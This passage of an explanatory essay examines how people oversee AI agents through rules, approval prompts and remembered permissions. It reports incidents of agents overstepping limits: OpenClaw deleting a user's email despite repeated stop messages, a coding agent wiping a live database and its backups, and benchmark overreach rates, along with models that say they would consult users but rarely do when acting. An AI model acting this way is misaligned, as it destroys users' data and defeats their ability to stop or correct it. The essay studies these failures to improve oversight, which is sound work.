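Before the simulated day, participants had also said what an agent should do in eight hypothetical cases, including buying an optional pass nobody had requested. People with rules were later prompted about 56 actions that matched cases where they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details. None of these approvals broke a rule, because the rule for those actions was "ask".

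People reported feeling highly in control under all three designs. None of the five ratings, which also covered effort and understanding, differed reliably between people with rules and the other groups. Joan could easily finish writing her rules feeling that she had dealt with the problem, when she had postponed most of it.

Yan suggests that before people choose a rule, products show them some of the actions it would send back to them. Products could also offer narrower rules. For instance, Joan might allow airport rides up to €50 and forbid extras, so she would get her ride without the lounge pass.

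Even a firm rule works only if software recognises which tools it covers. Yan built a system that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories such as spending and deleting. In simulations, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. These errors did not affect the experiment, which used categories checked by hand.

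### Were the approvals mistakes?

Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks did not require it. By that standard, calling the airport to confirm the flight was overreach, but 98 of the 109 people asked about the call approved it, and many were probably glad of it. Likewise, someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" and decides she wants it has given informed consent, even though the insurance wasn't her idea.

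Even with the call left out, people with rules stopped fewer actions. People asked to approve every action stopped 68% of the other six, while the published totals put the figure for people with rules at between 44% and 46%.

Regret would be a better measure of mistakes. At the end of the study, participants reviewed the actions that had gone ahead and could mark each one "Not what I wanted". Approving a purchase and then marking it that way is much clearer evidence of failed oversight than approving a useful phone call they hadn't requested.

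Another weakness is how people were assigned to groups. Yan first assigned participants at random. After exclusions, 94 people remained, only 16 of them in the rules group. Yan then recruited 19 more for that group alone. The later recruits do not explain the result, because without them the gap with full approval was even larger, at 25.0 points. But random assignment with equal odds would very rarely put only 16 of 94 people in one of three groups. More people may have dropped out when they had to write rules, and those who stayed may have been more agreeable.

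Nobody could lose money or privacy in the simulation, which probably made people in all three groups more willing to approve things. Yan was the only author and had no access to an ethics board, so the study had no ethics review. Fewer people therefore had to question the design and the labels before the study ran, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. Yan registered the main analyses and the criteria for excluding participants in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards, but the breakdown of rules and approvals was exploratory.

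I would trust the finding that people mostly chose "ask" more than the finding that rules made them approve more.

### A reviewer that only asks

The second group's 53.9% reflects users' decisions, not the automated reviewer's catch rate. The reviewer could only allow an action or pass it to the user, and it passed all seven overreach actions to users, who then approved 46% of them.

Claude Code's reviewer, by contrast, blocks an action and tells the agent to find another way. If Yan's reviewer had blocked everything it passed on, it would have stopped all the overreach, including the purchase of the $25 lounge pass. It would also have stopped three actions that the day's tasks required: moving a promotional email to the trash, deleting a duplicate itinerary and booking the ride to the airport, without which Joan might have missed her flight.

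The result weakens the idea that people will take prompts more seriously if software filters out the routine ones. Seven of the ten prompts in this group were about overreach, compared with seven of 18 for people asked to approve every action, yet this group refused no more often. They knew the agent would ask when it was unsure, but the prompts described each action as neutrally as in the other groups. A prompt such as "You didn't ask for this purchase" might have worked better.

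### Learning from earlier answers

If people put off writing firm rules, software could try to infer what they want from their answers to individual requests. Wu and colleagues asked 203 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. When the assistant requested a piece of data, such as a passport number for a travel booking, people could choose to always share it, share it once, refuse once or always refuse.

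The researchers then built a model to predict these decisions. It used each person's earlier answers, their background and attitudes, and the answers of people who had made similar choices. The table shows how its predictions improved as it received more of a person's history.

| Earlier requests the person had answered | Correct predictions | Would share data the person never wanted shared | Would withhold data the person always wanted shared |
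|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

A few answers clearly help. But 69% of the decisions in the test were to share, so a program that shared everything would have been right 69% of the time. Without any history, the model was slightly less accurate than that, although the model would have protected most of what people wanted to keep private.

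Wu and colleagues' test also used only the "always" and "never" answers, which left out the decisions that people found hardest to settle. When a task needed the data, people chose "always" 33.8% of the time on average and "never" 10.7%. In more than half of cases, they wanted the assistant to ask again next time, much as Yan's participants did. An assistant that predicted a firm yes or no in those cases would override their request to be asked.

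The model can also leave uncertain cases to the user. When it decided only the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but they made up only 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, it would decide about 26, get one or two of them wrong, and leave the other 74 to Joan.

The model correctly predicted every decision about hobbies and fitness goals, where mistakes matter least, but only 59.1% of decisions about payment details. In most of the errors about payment details, it withheld information that people were happy to share. It was also less accurate for people whose answers varied, as simple rules were for phone users. For one person, who shared freely for travel and health but often refused for shopping and finance, it was right 49% of the time.

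An assistant can also learn the wrong preferences from an accurate record of a person's choices. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and that software should not treat them as stable preferences. A choice may also rest on a misunderstanding. When people in Wu and colleagues' study wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. If Joan made that mistake, an assistant that learned from her answer could repeat it for years.

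Asking Joan a few questions about herself at the start may not tell software enough to predict what she would choose to share. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine language models details about 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including their experience with AI and their stated attitudes to privacy. The models then had to predict how each person had answered questions about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4% of the time.

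That model was right 42.7% of the time on the data from Wu and colleagues, while guessing the most common answer to each question was right 54.0% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because the guesses were based on participants' actual answers and the language model was given none. Neither number is comparable to the 85.1% above, because these predictions chose among four answers instead of two. Even so, a short questionnaire about privacy looks like a poor substitute for knowing someone's past decisions.

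### Approvals with limits

Software can also reuse an approval without guessing what else the user might want. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called ConLeash that remembers the limits of each approval. It describes every action by where information comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. A new action needs no prompt if it stays within an earlier approval on all four:

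new action ⊑ approval ⇔ source ⊑ source′, destination ⊑ destination′, sensitivity ⊆ sensitivity′ and effects ⊆ effects′

Here ⊑ and ⊆ mean "falls within", and the marked terms belong to the earlier approval. Suppose Joan lets her agent read ordinary files in her Lisbon folder. It can then read the hotel booking and the conference programme without asking again, but it must ask before opening her tax folder, deleting the booking or emailing the programme. A language model sorts each action into these categories and ordinary code compares it with the earlier approval, so the limits hold only if the model sorts the action correctly.

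Sixteen people who had used AI tools before tried ConLeash and a conventional prompt with the options "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". They chose "Always Allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the conventional prompt. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of the agent's actions based on earlier approvals. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred ConLeash.

In three further tasks, participants wrote their own prohibitions in plain English. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of these 48 rules. The other three, including "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret. That is a natural thing to say to an agent, so a product for the general public would need to ask the user what it means.

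Li and colleagues argue that the extra use of "Always Allow" made people safer because each approval had limits. This is true if the alternative is an unlimited approval. In one of their tasks, an agent emailed a project update to the right company and then sent confidential revenue figures to outside contractors. An unlimited approval for email would cover both, while ConLeash would require a new approval when the recipient changed.

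But a second prompt protects people only if they refuse it. ConLeash's favourable results concern which approvals people gave and how they felt about them, so they do not establish a higher catch rate. If people answered these prompts as Yan's participants answered theirs, they would often approve the new action too, and choosing "Always Allow" again would widen the limits.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions, in which ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond an earlier approval. Claude Code's automated reviewer flagged six. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was hardly fair, because that reviewer checks for dangerous actions and doesn't track what the user approved before. They also used ConLeash's own definition of a limit to decide which actions crossed one, so some of the 291 may have been what the user wanted.

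### Would Joan notice a mistake?

Joan would soon discover some wrong predictions, such as her agent refusing to give an airline her date of birth, because the booking would stop. But if the agent wrongly sent her passport scan to a hotel, the booking would go through and she would see no prompt.

Based on the error rates in the test by Wu and colleagues, the assistant wrongly refused to share about 780 times and wrongly shared about 350 times. A user would therefore mostly see the assistant being too cautious, and might loosen its settings. The assistant would then wrongly share more often, and she can't see those errors.

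People don't seem to anticipate these errors either. Li and colleagues described to 16 participants four cases in which a conventional "Always Allow" later covered something more harmful. Most participants had not expected this, and their median concern was the highest possible in every case. They recognised the problem when a researcher explained it, but an agent that reuses an approval too broadly doesn't explain that it is doing so.

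*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a developer's past behaviour when to check in. The agent briefly explains why it is asking, and afterwards it summarises the session's check-ins. This should help a developer correct needless questions. It is harder to correct an agent that has wrongly learned to act without asking, because a skipped check-in comes with no explanation and does not appear in the summary.

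A list of what the agent did without asking would help more, especially if it showed the earlier answer each decision was based on. Joan would probably object to an entry such as "Sent your passport scan to the hotel because you shared it with an airline in March". She would then need a way to withdraw the permission, and few of the research systems Michael and Roesner examined provide one.

The agent could also check its predictions by asking Joan about some of them at random. If it asked about a tenth of the decisions it was confident enough to make alone, she would see a wrong one about once in every 700 requests, at the rates Wu and colleagues measured. Checking payments and identity documents more often would probably find the serious mistakes sooner.

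## When people misjudge what a control covers

A rule or a remembered approval protects people only if it covers what they think it covers. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she lost email to OpenClaw, the agent the computer science students had also tried, even though she had told it to wait.

### An inbox and an instruction to wait

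Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, OpenClaw was already archiving old email from other accounts when she asked it to look at one more inbox. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and a screenshot of the conversation. Yue had asked for suggestions about what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

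The agent started deleting anyway. At 6:00 pm she asked from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands. She had to run to the Mac mini to shut the agent down.

Accounts of the damage differ. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Yue lost her entire inbox. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) put the loss at more than 200 emails and called it irreversible. The screenshot fits a partial loss better, because a comment in the agent's commands exempted recent mail and anything on a list of messages to keep. The comment also mentions the trash, from which people can usually recover mail for a while, so some of the loss may have been temporary.

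Yue blamed compaction, in which the software replaces the older parts of a long session with a summary because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the agent lost her instruction as a result. That would explain why the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But this is her own diagnosis, and she does not appear to have published the summary or full logs that would confirm it.

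Two details complicate Yue's explanation. Another user suspected that OpenClaw had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find and had not worked out that part, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said yes. This is weak evidence against compaction, since her question may have reminded the agent of the instruction.

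Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored messages she had only just sent. OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) covered a new version of the software two days after her post. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), this version added two phrases Yue had typed to those that halt the agent: "stop openclaw" and, if those are the exact words, "do not do that." The notes don't mention her, but they suggest that the earlier software had treated these messages as ordinary conversation. "Stop don't do anything" may still not work, because the software recognizes a stop phrase only when it is the whole message.

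Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of good results had made her overconfident. Afterwards the agent apologised and reported that it had saved a "hard rule" to get her approval before acting. But that rule also depends on a model reading and following it, so it is no more binding than the instruction that had just failed.

### The boundary a person relies on

Ting Yan, who ran the experiment on standing rules, also analysed similar cases that people had reported by early September 2026. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* introduces the term "perceived control contract" for the boundary a person relies on when letting an agent proceed without asking again. This boundary can combine rules enforced by code, written instructions, labels on the screen and the agent's past behaviour. Yue relied on a one-sentence instruction and several weeks in which the agent had behaved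 well.

Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. Fourteen involved Claude Code, 12 Codex and four Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The table sorts them by the gap between what the person relied on and what the software enforced.

| Gap | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken control: the person understood it correctly, but it failed | 3 | Gemini CLI listed 14 "deny" rules as active, then twice deleted a branch (a separate line of work on the code) |
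| Unclear enforcement: the control worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered | 17 | Claude Code applied a folder's safety rules only if the agent opened a file with one particular tool |
| An instruction taken for a hard limit | 5 | A user told Gemini CLI to show old notes before deleting them, and it deleted thousands of current ones |
| Unseen capability: the person did not know the agent could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address ended up in the records of ten code changes |

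In the Claude Code example, the product's instructions for automated mode favored typed commands over the file-reading tool, so the safety rules never loaded. One command put an invisible character into a file. By the time the user noticed days later, the damaged file had reached the backups, so restoring from them brought the damage back.

The case of the deleted notes resembles Yue's. The user had written the instruction without punctuation, and a commenter pointed out that the agent could have misread it. Whether or not it did, only the model's interpretation of that instruction could make the agent wait.

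In 23 of the 30 episodes, these people could point to documented behaviour, a setting, an instruction or the agent's past conduct as a reason to expect that all would go well. But they almost never said which of these the software would enforce.

A control can also block more than people expect. Some users of the Codex desktop app had given it full access and set approval to "never", which seems to allow the app to do anything. The app still blocked deletions they had explicitly authorized, because a hidden setting for each task overrode the visible one. They could not approve the deletions either, because they had turned approval requests off.

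### Unclear or broken?

Yan counts seventeen cases of unclear enforcement and three broken controls, which suggests to Yan that the way to address most of these failures is to show people what a control covers, not to make controls more reliable. This conclusion depends on where one draws the line between unclear and broken. Yan counts the folder rules as unclear because the software loaded them as designed, but a user could reasonably call a safety rule broken if the agent's normal way of editing files bypasses it.

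The choice of label affects the remedy. A notice could explain which tool activates the rules, but many people in the studies of prompts and permissions would not have read it. Loading the rules for every edit would also protect people who never read the notice.

Yan classified the episodes alone and did not carry out a planned check of whether the same cases would get the same labels a second time. Yan deliberately chose reports detailed enough to reconstruct. Another 510 promising reports remained unread, and the last batch Yan read still contained new kinds of fault. Twelve of the 30 explanations rest on the reporter's account alone. The counts therefore can't show how often such failures happen or which product is safest.

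The same caution applies to the counts of when people noticed. In 16 episodes they noticed only after damage had occurred, in nine during the action, and in five after the action but before it had further effects. No report described anyone noticing before the action began. This is unsurprising, because someone who spots a bad action in advance can refuse it and has little to report. Damage also gives people a reason to file a report, which probably inflates the 16.

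Some of the delays are still informative. One user turned on a "demo mode" for screen sharing, and it silently disabled their project permissions for three days. The product's diagnostic check reported no problem, so even a careful user would have had trouble noticing.

### What a stop leaves behind

People's attempts to intervene fully contained the problem in six of the 30 episodes, partly in eight and not at all in another eight. In the other eight, people did not try to intervene or the outcome is unclear from the report.

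A stop button usually prevents the next step, but it does not reverse steps already taken, and it may not recall a request the agent has sent to another service. Suppose Joan stops her agent while it is buying a flight. The airline may already have charged her card, although the agent has not yet recorded a booking. If she tells it to try again, she may pay twice. In a Codex episode, a retry duplicated work without anyone pressing stop, because one part of the software reported an error after another part had completed the change.

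An agent may also respond to "stop" by taking a new action. A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking whether the command would destroy unsaved work.

Restarting can be just as uncertain. One Codex user resumed a session after an unexpected shutdown and finished the work. After two more restarts, the newer conversation had disappeared and an old checkpoint had returned with a Continue button. The user didn't press it, because rerunning the old step might have repeated its real effects.

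Yan was able to trace a related fault in the code. Codex saved the later work correctly but displayed an older point in the conversation, because it could not read a usage figure stored as the decimal 82.0. Developers merged a fix on 2 September 2026 that prevents new cases but does not repair histories already stuck. Users had to correct those by editing the saved files themselves.

Yan derives three design requirements from such cases. An interface should show where a permission applies, including which part of the software enforces it and what can switch it off. After a stop, it should show which actions were completed and which were cancelled. It should also show which state a recovery restores, since restoring a conversation does not restore deleted files or cancel a payment.

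Yan offers these as proposals to test. The second and third look more promising than the first. People who have just stopped an agent want to know what it did, whereas details about a permission's scope would often appear when people are trying to start a task and have little patience for reading.

### Failures beyond coding

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. They define agents broadly, and 453 of the incidents involved systems that did little without a person, including chatbots and voice assistants. They place Yue's case among 42 incidents in which an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed.

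In another 60 incidents, people could see the problem but had no real chance to act in time. Fifty-four of those involved systems working largely on their own. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, probably too fast for even a perfect stop button to prevent. The agent used an access key that was issued for managing internet domain names but also allowed it to delete the database.

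Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally had to go outside the interface. Yue had to reach her computer. In Germany, a man could not use his phone to stop a voice assistant playing loud music in his flat at 2 am, so police entered to unplug it.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work. They found 4,367 posts describing at least one such failure and sorted the failures into 23 categories. They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. The failures these users considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

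People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it could happen. Experience may teach users what to look for, but people who had a failure without noticing it would also say they never had it, which would produce the same pattern. Fewer participants reported exposure of sensitive information than any other failure. It may be rare, or the people affected may not have found out. These ratings are opinions about how easy failures are to notice, whereas the studies of traces tested whether people found actual errors.

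### What a rate of 19.2% means

Collections of complaints and incidents can't show how often agents overreach, because nobody counts the uneventful tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the rate in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* by giving agents 286 test tasks. They ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework.

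The researchers write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one. Their test does not show that this rate holds in everyday use. Forty-four of the tasks recreate documented cases in which an agent overstepped, and the other 242 are synthetic variations. Every task includes some pressure to overstep, such as a tempting shortcut or so much material that the agent may lose track of an early limit, as Yue believes her agent did. In 118 tasks, the pressure comes from malicious text. The researchers also deliberately left the unauthorized action possible, so only the model's own restraint could prevent it.

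The figure could also miss some overreach, because the researchers counted only the unauthorized actions they had listed for each task. Each run had a five-minute limit, so the test cannot show what happens to an instruction over several days.

Comparisons within the test are more useful to someone like Joan. The agent overreached in 19.1% of the runs in which it completed its task, so a finished task did not show that the agent had stayed within its limits. More than a third of the overreach occurred in tasks where it caused no direct harm, and a user might never discover those cases.

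Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The "user" was a language model told to refuse anything unauthorized. Real people would probably refuse less reliably, as Yan's participants did when an agent proposed a lounge pass. The agents also chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference.

### What "deny" means elsewhere

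When Joan denies a phone app access to her camera, the operating system refuses the app's requests, whether or not the app understands or agrees with her decision. After years of this, she could reasonably expect "deny" to work the same way on an agent. But an agent's maker can use similar words for much weaker mechanisms, as in these three ways of protecting an inbox.

| What Joan does | What holds the agent back | How it could fail |
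|---|---|---|
| Types "don't delete anything until I say so" | The model reads the request and complies | The model misreads the request, or compaction removes it |
| Sets deletion to "Needs approval" | The product decides when to ask her | The product treats her original request as approval, as Claude did with an email draft |
| Gives the agent read-only access to her mail | The mail service refuses to delete | The agent can also reach the mailbox through her signed-in browser |

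All three would look the same to Joan on a day when the agent has no reason to delete anything. Written instructions also work well enough to earn people's trust. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) tested three models on cases where a written policy settled what to do, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. Yue's good weeks were therefore not luck, but she could not learn from them what would happen once the instruction was missing from the text the model read.

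Asking the agent what it would do is not a reliable check either. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and asked whether they would go ahead or consult the user first. The models then carried out similar tasks with tools. All ten chose to consult the user less often when acting than when answering the question, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

Joan could test a rule by telling the agent to delete a worthless email and seeing whether anything blocks it. A similar test would probably have exposed the faulty Gemini CLI rules, which the developer had checked only by viewing them in a list. But it would have missed the gap in Claude Code's folder rules if the agent had happened to use a tool the rules covered. Yue did run a trial, but it went well because the inbox was small.

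After their own incidents, some developers in Yan's sample stopped relying on the agent to follow a rule and turned to mechanisms they could inspect. One added a program that checks every file change before it happens. Joan is unlikely to write such a program, but she could choose read-only access if her agent offers it. The agent could then suggest what to delete, and she would delete it herself.
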